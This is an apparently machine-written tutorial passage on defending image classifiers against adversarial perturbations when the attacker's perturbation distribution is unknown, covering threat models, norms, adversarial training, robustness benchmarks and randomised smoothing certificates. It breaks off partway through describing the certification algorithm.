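# Robustness to adversarial perturbations when the attacker's perturbation distribution is unknown

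## What an attacker may change and what a defender may not know

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input to make the classifier mislabel it, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Defences usually rely on assumptions about which changes an attacker can make and how the attacker chooses among them. When the perturbation distribution is unknown, the defender has to protect the classifier without some of those assumptions.

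*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that a hardly perceptible change, computed to raise a network's error, could make it mislabel every image tested. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2017; first published in 2013) approached the problem from computer security and used a similar method to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

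An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and submits $x+\delta$ to the classifier $f$. For an image, $x$ is a list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1. A loss $L(f(x),y)$ grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Training normally uses a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A smooth loss has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Training changes the network to lower the loss, and an attacker changes only the input to raise it.

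A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (untargeted) or one particular wrong label (targeted). A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. Capabilities are the changes the attacker can make. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the version that is still standard, in which the attacker knows the model and the defence, cannot change the training data, and may add any perturbation whose norm is at most a budget $\epsilon$.

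### Norms and budgets

A norm reduces a whole perturbation to one number, its size. Take an image of two pixels and suppose the attacker raises the first by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.4, so that $\delta=(0.3,-0.4)$. Three norms give three sizes:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes: $0.3+0.4=0.7$.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$.
- L-infinity takes the largest single change: $0.4$.

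A norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose size is at most the budget. With a budget of 0.45, this $\delta$ lies inside the L-infinity ball and outside the other two. On a plane with one axis per pixel, the L-infinity ball is a square, the L2 ball is a disc inside it, and the L1 ball is a diamond inside the disc.

The three norms give much more different sizes for the same change when an image has more pixels. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ numbers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common budget for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255 in L-infinity, or about 3% of the brightness range. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 makes a change of L2 size 1.74 and L1 size 96, so a budget can't be interpreted without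 knowing its norm.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the L-infinity limit as a model of many tiny simultaneous changes and the L2 limit as a cap on their overall size, and adds that neither perfectly models human perception. A perturbation set also doesn't have to be a norm ball. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width and height. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person, but the rotation changes so many pixels that its norm is large. Other domains can have different constraints. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) cites the criticism that network security research has borrowed its threat models from computer vision, although an attacker on a network has to send traffic that still obeys the protocol.

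### The set, the distribution and the search

People use "the attack" loosely for three things. The perturbation set contains every change the attacker may make. A perturbation distribution assigns probabilities to those changes. A search algorithm is a procedure for finding a change in the set that causes an error. The best-known search algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves back into the set if the step has left it.

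Engstrom and colleagues tested one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier on a fixed set of perturbations, rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels each way. They varied only how they picked the perturbation from that set.

| How the perturbation was picked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 92.62% |
| One random draw | 60.93% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.69% |
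| Worst of 10 random draws | 20.13% |
| Worst on a grid of 775 combinations | 2.80% |

The random draw measures performance under a distribution. The three rows below it are searches of the same set, and their results differ by sixty percentage points. Gradient search lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random draw did, because the loss has many low peaks across rotations and shifts and the search stops at one of them. A defender who ran only that search would report 63% accuracy for a classifier that fails on almost every image.

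Engstrom and colleagues stress that gradient search works far better on norm balls in pixel space. Robey (2024) notes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that even there, nothing guarantees that the search finds the true worst case. A defence can also make gradient-based attacks fail without removing the harmful perturbations. Carlini and colleagues give the example of gradient masking, where the defence distorts the gradients.

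PGD often starts from a random point in the set, but it does not model a distribution over perturbations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the random start is a numerical convenience, because the worst point is the same wherever the search begins. Random noise is a poor substitute for that search. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that computed perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error every time. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors 5% of the time.

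### Three ways to average the loss

A risk is an expected loss over the inputs that the classifier will meet. Let $D$ be the distribution of clean inputs and their labels, $\Delta$ the perturbation set, $\omega$ a distribution over $\Delta$, and $\mathcal{P}$ a family of such distributions. The average risk draws the perturbation from one known distribution:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\,[L(f(x+\delta),y)]$$

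The worst-case risk takes the most harmful member of the set for each input:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

The worst average risk takes the most harmful distribution in the family:

$$R_{\text{fam}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\sup_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\,[L(f(x+\delta),y)]$$

"Sup" is the least upper bound, which is the maximum wherever one exists. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compare the average and worst-case risks in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. Adversarial training tries to minimize the worst-case risk by training on the worst perturbations that an attack can find. Wang and colleagues proposed the worst average because earlier work on averages assumed the distribution was known. They state it as a probability of answering correctly, so they take a minimum where the version stated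 as a loss takes a maximum.

Provided that $\omega$ belongs to the family and every distribution in the family stays within $\Delta$, the three always fall in the same order:

$$R_{\text{avg}}\le R_{\text{fam}}\le R_{\text{worst}}$$

The left inequality holds because the worst distribution in a family is at least as bad as any given distribution in it, and the right one holds because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. Wang and colleagues prove this for the 0-1 loss. They also prove that the worst average equals the worst case when the family includes every distribution, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst point.

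An invented example shows how much the error rate depends on how perturbations are chosen. Suppose the allowed set for an image contains 100 perturbations, 3 of which cause an error. If perturbations are drawn uniformly, the model misclassifies the image 3% of the time. An attacker who can search the whole set always finds a perturbation that works, so the worst-case risk for this image is 100%. If each harmful perturbation is ten times as likely as each harmless one, the model misclassifies the image 30/127 of the time, or about 24%.

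A defender who does not know the distribution may still be sure that no single perturbation has a probability above 10%. The worst distribution under this cap puts 10% on each of the three bad points, so the worst average risk is 30%. That risk falls to 3% if the cap is 1%, because only uniform noise is then possible, and rises to 100% if the cap is one third. The worst average risk is therefore only as informative as the defender's reasons for ruling distributions out.

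Which figure matters depends on whether anyone is searching for harmful perturbations. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training gives too much weight to rare points and lowers ordinary accuracy. They propose to count an input as a failure only when the share of harmful perturbations exceeds a tolerance. The image above would pass at a tolerance of 5% and fail at 1%. This is reasonable for noise that nobody controls, but much less so against a person who can try again. For that image, an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier, but can draw perturbations at random and check each one, has a 26% chance of finding a harmful one within 10 draws and a 95% chance within 100.

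### Robust accuracy and adaptive attacks

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs for which no perturbation in the set causes an error. Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so in practice it is the share that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, since a stronger attack may exist. The 63% and the 3% in the rotation experiment are both upper bounds. A proof that no perturbation in the set changes the prediction gives a lower bound. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, can provide such a proof, up to a small chance of sampling error.

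A measured robustness figure is more trustworthy when the attacker tried harder to defeat the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the attacker as specialising the attack by "studying the defense and looking for ways to defeat it". A well-known attack run with its default settings is not adaptive, because its designers tuned it against older defences.

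*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examines thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences and reduced their accuracy well below the reported figures, mostly with simpler attacks than the defenders had used. They tailored existing techniques to each defence, and no single attack would have worked on all of them.

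### Four kinds of ignorance

Those thirteen defences failed even though their designers had chosen the perturbation set. A defender outside the laboratory may know much less. *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dai and Mittal, 2022) distinguishes full knowledge, where the defender can write the attacker's perturbations as a formula or generate them on demand, from partial knowledge, where the defender has only approximations. It places most research, including adversarial training and randomised smoothing, under full knowledge. A finer division than these two levels has four cases.

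1. The defender knows the set but not the attack method. The operator of an online image classifier may accept that attackers will keep every pixel within 8/255, and still not know how they will search. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* describes three methods that work without access to gradients: one estimates them from repeated queries, one searches at random, and one uses nothing but the final label.
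2. The defender knows the set but not the distribution within it. A camera's specification may limit the size of the sensor noise without giving its pattern, which, as Wang and colleagues note, can depend on the picture and grow stronger in dark regions.
3. The defender knows the set only through examples. A spam filter's operator has an archive of emails in which spammers disguised telltale words or added harmless ones, two tricks that Biggio and colleagues mention. The archive does not contain the rule that produced them, or the variants that spammers have yet to send.
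4. The defender does not know the set at all. A bank hardens its cheque reader against faint changes to pixels, and customers then feed in cheques at a tilt.

The worst-case risk over a known set bounds the harm from every point in the set, however the attacker chose it, so it covers both an unknown method and an unknown distribution. If the distribution is unknown but the defender can justify a family of distributions, the worst average risk over that family is a less pessimistic measure. If the defender has only examples, someone must first infer a set from them, and either risk is only as good as that inference. If the set is unknown, the defender has nothing to substitute for $\Delta$.

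Sometimes the defender knows the norm but not the budget, which is a mild form of the fourth case. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) treats this as the realistic situation, since attack strength is often unknown or changes after deployment. In that paper, a CIFAR-10 network trained for the lowest of five budgets was 95.09% accurate at that budget, 57.86% at the next and 0% at the highest.

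Misjudging the kind of change can hurt a defender more than misjudging its size. Engstrom and colleagues also tested classifiers adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations. Under the worst rotation and shift on the grid, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had 6.02% accuracy, compared with 2.80% for the ordinary one. On handwritten digits, the task closest to the cheque reader's, the adversarially trained classifier had 1.20% accuracy, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary one.

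## Adversarial training against a fixed set of perturbations

Many early defences targeted particular attacks, and a new attack could undo them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead had the defender first specify a perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker may make, and then train the classifier to keep its loss low across the whole set. If training fully succeeds, no attack confined to the set can work, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

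A fixed set also makes a robustness claim refutable, as Carlini and colleagues demand, and gives competing defences the same test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a public ranking based on such a test, but they concede that robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations is "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary because researchers choose the norm bound so that the true label should stay the same for every perturbation within it. A classifier that changes its answer within the bound has made a mistake, and any set that contains all these perturbations is at least as hard to defend against.

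Adversarial training has also held up better than most other defences. Croce and colleagues say that two early adversarially trained models have withstood many thorough evaluations. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that combines a network's internal representations at several noisy resolutions. Adaptive attacks cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, because much of its apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

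### The min-max objective

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the worst-case risk:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald. The formulation is also a limiting case of a Bayesian model that represents the attacker as a probability distribution.

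Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy over a norm ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Adversarial training therefore uses PGD to approximate the maximum.

### One training step

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used typical settings for CIFAR-10: an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255 each.

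1. It draws a random starting perturbation $\delta^0$ inside the ball for each image.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It projects the result back into the ball by cutting off any change larger than 8/255. Implementations also keep the pixel values themselves between 0 and 1.
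4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has taken ten steps.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their correct labels, and updates the weights to lower that loss.

The attack steps follow the formula

$$\delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_\Delta\Big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

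where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose one pixel value starts with a change of +5/255 and its gradient stays positive. The change becomes +7/255 after one step. The next step would take it to +9/255, and projection returns it to +8/255. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to cross the whole interval from −8/255 to +8/255, so a bad starting point does not trap the search on one side. For an L2 ball, PGD usually steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and projection shrinks any perturbation that has become too long.

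The program then discards the perturbations and computes new ones the next time the images appear, because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several random starts per batch, since each image gets a new start on every pass through the data. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with the ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

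### How the norm changes what a classifier learns

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$ and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive for a right answer. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. With budget $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm,

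$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\;y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The quantity $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights. It is the L1 norm against an L-infinity attacker, the L2 norm against an L2 attacker, and the L-infinity norm against an L1 attacker.

Take $w=(3,-1)$, $x=(1,1)$, the label +1 and a budget of 0.6. The clean margin is $3-1=2$. An L-infinity attacker can change both features by up to 0.6, so the best attack lowers the first and raises the second by the full amount, giving $(0.4,1.6)$. This reduces the margin by $0.6\times(3+1)=2.4$ to $1.2-1.6=-0.4$, so the classifier is wrong.

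An L2 attacker has to divide the budget between the features. Its best attack is to move $x$ directly against $w$, to about $(0.43,1.19)$, which lowers the margin by $0.6\times\sqrt{10}\approx1.9$. The attack fails because a margin of about 0.1 remains. An L1 attacker does best to use the whole budget on the first feature, which lowers the margin by 1.8.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is thus ordinary training with $\epsilon\|w\|_q$ subtracted from every margin. The choice of norm can reverse the order of two classifiers that do equally well on clean data. Here are two sets of weights for the input $x=(2,1)$ with label +1 and a budget of 1:

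| Weights | Clean margin | Worst margin, L-infinity | Worst margin, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2.0 | 2.76 |

Of these two classifiers, the one that ignores the second feature is better against L-infinity attacks, and the one that uses both features is better against L2 attacks. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so each extra feature the classifier relies on gives the attacker another way to change its output. An L2 attacker gains less from extra features because it must divide its budget among them.

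The difference is much larger for images. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 gives all 3,072 inputs weights of equal size, scaled so that their L2 norm is 1. Their L1 norm is then about 55, and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the margin by 1.74. A classifier with a single nonzero weight of 1 has the same L2 norm, but the same attack lowers its margin by only 0.03. An L2 attack with any given budget lowers both margins equally. The defender's choice of norm therefore affects which features the classifier will tend to rely on, even if the defender chose the norm for convenience.

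### Updating the weights at the worst perturbation

When the program updates the weights, it treats the perturbation as a constant, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient computed this way equals the gradient of the maximum loss when the loss is continuously differentiable and a single perturbation attains the maximum. A small change in the weights moves the worst perturbation slightly, but the loss is already at its highest point in the set, so that movement has only a second-order effect on it.

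The linear example is consistent with this. Under the L-infinity attack, the worst margin is $w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is $x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)=(0.4,1.6)$. This is the attacked input $x+\delta$, which is also the gradient of $w\cdot(x+\delta)$ when $\delta$ is held fixed.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that common network components have kinks where no gradient exists, and that PGD finds only approximate maxima. Ties are also a problem, because a step that lowers the loss at one of several equally bad perturbations can raise it at another. The evidence for using the gradient anyway comes from their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training.

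### What is lost when PGD misses the maximum

When PGD does not reach the maximum loss, training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case risk, so a low training loss does not show that the model is robust to the perturbations the search missed. The weight update may also be computed at the wrong perturbed input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one signed gradient step that uses the whole L-infinity budget. This step reaches the worst point in the ball for a linear classifier, but it may miss that point for a deep network, whose loss is nonlinear within the ball. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, did poorly on clean images, and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable substitute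 for PGD in training.

The evidence for PGD is better. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the ball of allowed perturbations around each of several images. The searches ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD. They acknowledged that repeated gradient searches could miss isolated higher peaks, if any exist.

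Even if PGD finds the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy, it may miss one that causes an error, which is what the defender cares about. Suppose a classifier has three labels. One perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 40% and each wrong label 30%. Another gives the correct label 45% and one wrong label 55%. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error. Robey argues that adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and the defender optimise different objectives.

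### TRADES and robust overfitting

Training only on worst-case images tends to lower accuracy on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case in small networks. These networks learned to classify clean images under ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. Larger networks could fit both clean and perturbed images, so robustness requires more capacity than ordinary accuracy.

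TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets the defender set the balance. It starts from the fact that robust error is the sum of two parts: the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the share it gets right until some allowed perturbation changes the answer. The training objective has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

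KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities for the perturbed image differ from those for the clean one. The second term penalises only this difference and does not use the correct label. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5.

Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting. As training continues, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, while robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described this pattern in 2020 and found that stopping near the peak matched the gains of most newer training methods. More data also helps, and recent work often gets it from image generators. The problem persists at scale. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues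 (2025) saw the loss oscillate during training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, which led to overfitting they had to counteract.

### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, and one searches at random without gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the ranked models with ordinary classifiers. The leaders were:

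| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

For comparison, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the same L-infinity budget. TRADES splits robust error into errors on clean images and additional errors caused by attacks. The current CIFAR-10 leader under the L-infinity threat model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, and attacks cause it to misclassify a further 18.3%.

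Part of the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers arises because the ordinary ones have more modern designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, 3.5 for L2 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

All three leaders use the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised the L-infinity figure on CIFAR-10 by 1.57 points, from 73.71% to 75.28%. It also raised the other CIFAR-10 figure from 84.97% and the ImageNet figure from 59.56%. The replacement also blocks gradients for the values it changes,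 which can make gradient-based attacks less effective. Some of the 1.57-point gain may therefore reflect attacks having more trouble finding perturbations that work. Adversarial training accounts for the other 73.71 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues achieved the 73.71% by training with TRADES on 300 million synthetic images. They fitted curves relating robustness to computing power, data and model size, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with their methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors.

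In a small study, people also scored only around 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool this network. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to images that no longer fit their original labels. If they are right, 8/255 is too large a budget for some CIFAR-10 images, because their true label does not stay the same throughout the ball. In that case, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for this set.

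The leaderboard figures may be optimistic. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that some synthetic training images closely resemble test images, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to test images, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

Larger-scale training has produced better ImageNet results than any on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on billions of low-resolution web images, with only two or three attack steps per image. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images, 71.0% under L-infinity attack and 70.4% under L2 attack. Wu and colleagues report 71.54% under AutoAttack. RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet. Figures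 from different papers are comparable only when the norm and the perturbation budget match.

The choice of budget also affects how models rank. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured the robust accuracy of 30 defended models over a range of budgets. Away from the standard budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the L-infinity ranking. A model that leads at 8/255 may therefore not lead at other budgets, so a defender who is unsure of the budget needs to know robust accuracy across the whole range.

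### Which kinds of ignorance it covers

Adversarial training partly addresses the problem of an unknown attack method. It uses PGD in place of all other methods of searching the same perturbation set, and this has worked well in practice. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD, and it was 46.8% accurate under an attack with a different loss function, about the same as under 20-step PGD. Accuracy stayed above 64% under perturbations computed on other networks.

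Together, more recent attacks reduce accuracy only slightly more than AutoAttack does. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with the best result for each image from a pool of newer attacks. On every model, AutoAttack removed between 98.3% and 99.9% as much accuracy as the best of the pool, averaged over L-infinity budgets. The attacks in the pool all follow gradients, so the result supports the conjecture about gradient-based attacks but can't rule out harmful perturbations that gradients do not reveal.

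Adversarial training protects against an unknown distribution over the allowed perturbations only on images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. A classifier with 75% robust accuracy misclassifies a quarter of images under attack. For the images in that quarter that it classifies correctly when unperturbed, how often it fails depends on how the attacker chooses perturbations.

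The training objective gives no guarantee for perturbations outside the set, because a maximum taken over perturbations of up to 8/255 doesn't include one of 9/255. On handwritten digits, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 remained robust at budgets up to that value, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above it. A defender can enlarge the set, for instance by training on several norms, but must still specify what it contains.

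## Randomised smoothing and its certificates

A test of robust accuracy can miss harmful perturbations, as it did for the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. A proof that no perturbation in a given set changes a prediction rules out every attack within that set, including attacks that don't follow gradients. The proof holds however much the attacker knows about the model and however often they try, so the defender doesn't need to know the attack method or the perturbation distribution as long as the perturbations stay within the set.

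It is hard to prove that a large network is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) surveyed the methods that analyse a network directly and found none that worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Exact methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, but they had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, the network's internal values. Conservative methods are faster, but they sometimes fail to certify a prediction that is robust. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from the network's votes on noisy copies of the input. The proof concerns only these votes, so it doesn't require analysing the network itself.

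### Voting over noisy copies

Let $f$ be any classifier, here called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise $\eta$ is added to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Each pixel value receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which the defender chooses.

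The defender adds the noise, which is not a model of the attacker's behaviour. The attacker picks $\delta$ and submits $x+\delta$. The defender then draws $\eta$ many times and runs $f$ on each $x+\delta+\eta$. The attacker may know $\sigma$ but not the individual draws, which come afterwards. The defender knows the distribution of $\eta$ exactly because they chose it, and they need no assumption about which $\delta$ is likely.

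The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 size of about 28, while the method can certify only radii below 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one.

Smoothing uses the base classifier's tolerance of random noise to make the smoothed classifier $g$ resistant to chosen perturbations, but it does not protect the base classifier itself. The base classifier can be right on nearly every noisy copy of an image and still have an adversarial example close to the original, like the digit-reading network that Szegedy and colleagues tested.

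### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that $f$ labels noisy copies of $x$ as class A with probability at least $p_A$, and as any other class with probability at most $p_B\le p_A$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g(x+\delta)$ is A for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula becomes

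$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the certified radius is about 0.64, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$. If the defender also knows that no other class gets more than 4% of the votes, the more general formula gives 0.76.

The proof for two classes has three steps.

1. Noisy copies of the clean input follow a Gaussian $X$ centred at $x$. Noisy copies of the attacked input follow a Gaussian $Y$ of the same shape centred at $x+\delta$. The defender knows that $f$ gives label A to at least a share $p_A$ of $X$, and wants to show that it gives label A to more than half of $Y$.
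2. Many base classifiers are consistent with what the defender knows, so the proof looks for the worst of them. Imagine an opponent who designs $f$. The opponent must give label A to points that carry a total probability of $p_A$ under $X$, and wants those points to carry as little probability as possible under $Y$. The price of each point is the ratio of the two densities:

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

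   The price depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it rises in that direction. The opponent therefore gives label A to the points furthest back, and continues forward until their total probability under $X$ reaches $p_A$. These points form a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, confirms that no other region does better for the opponent, because any exchange would replace cheap points with dearer ones.
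3. Measure position along $\delta$ from $x$, in units of $\sigma$. Under $X$ this position is a standard normal variable, so the boundary lies at $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Under $Y$ its mean moves to $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, and the half-space keeps a probability of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

   This exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 moves the Gaussian by one standard deviation. The worst-case base classifier's vote for A falls from 90% to 61%, so A still wins. At size 0.64, the vote falls to 50%. With more than two classes, the same argument gives a lower bound on the vote for A and an upper bound on the vote for its closest rival. As the perturbation grows, the lower bound falls and the upper bound rises until they meet at $R$.

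The proof holds for any architecture of $f$ and any training method. Without more information about $f$, a defender cannot certify a radius larger than $R$, because for any $\delta$ longer than $R$, the half-space classifier matches the known probabilities but its smoothed version $g$ changes its prediction.

For a linear base classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. For example, the classifier with weights $(3,-1)$ has a margin of 2 at the input $(1,1)$, so the input is $2/\sqrt{10}\approx0.632$ from the boundary. Under noise with $\sigma=0.5$, the classifier keeps its label 89.7% of the time, which gives a certified radius of $0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.897)\approx0.632$, equal to that distance. A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the smoothed network may be robust well beyond the certified radius.

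### From votes to certificates

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' certification algorithm works as follows with their usual settings.

1. It runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label as its candidate for A.
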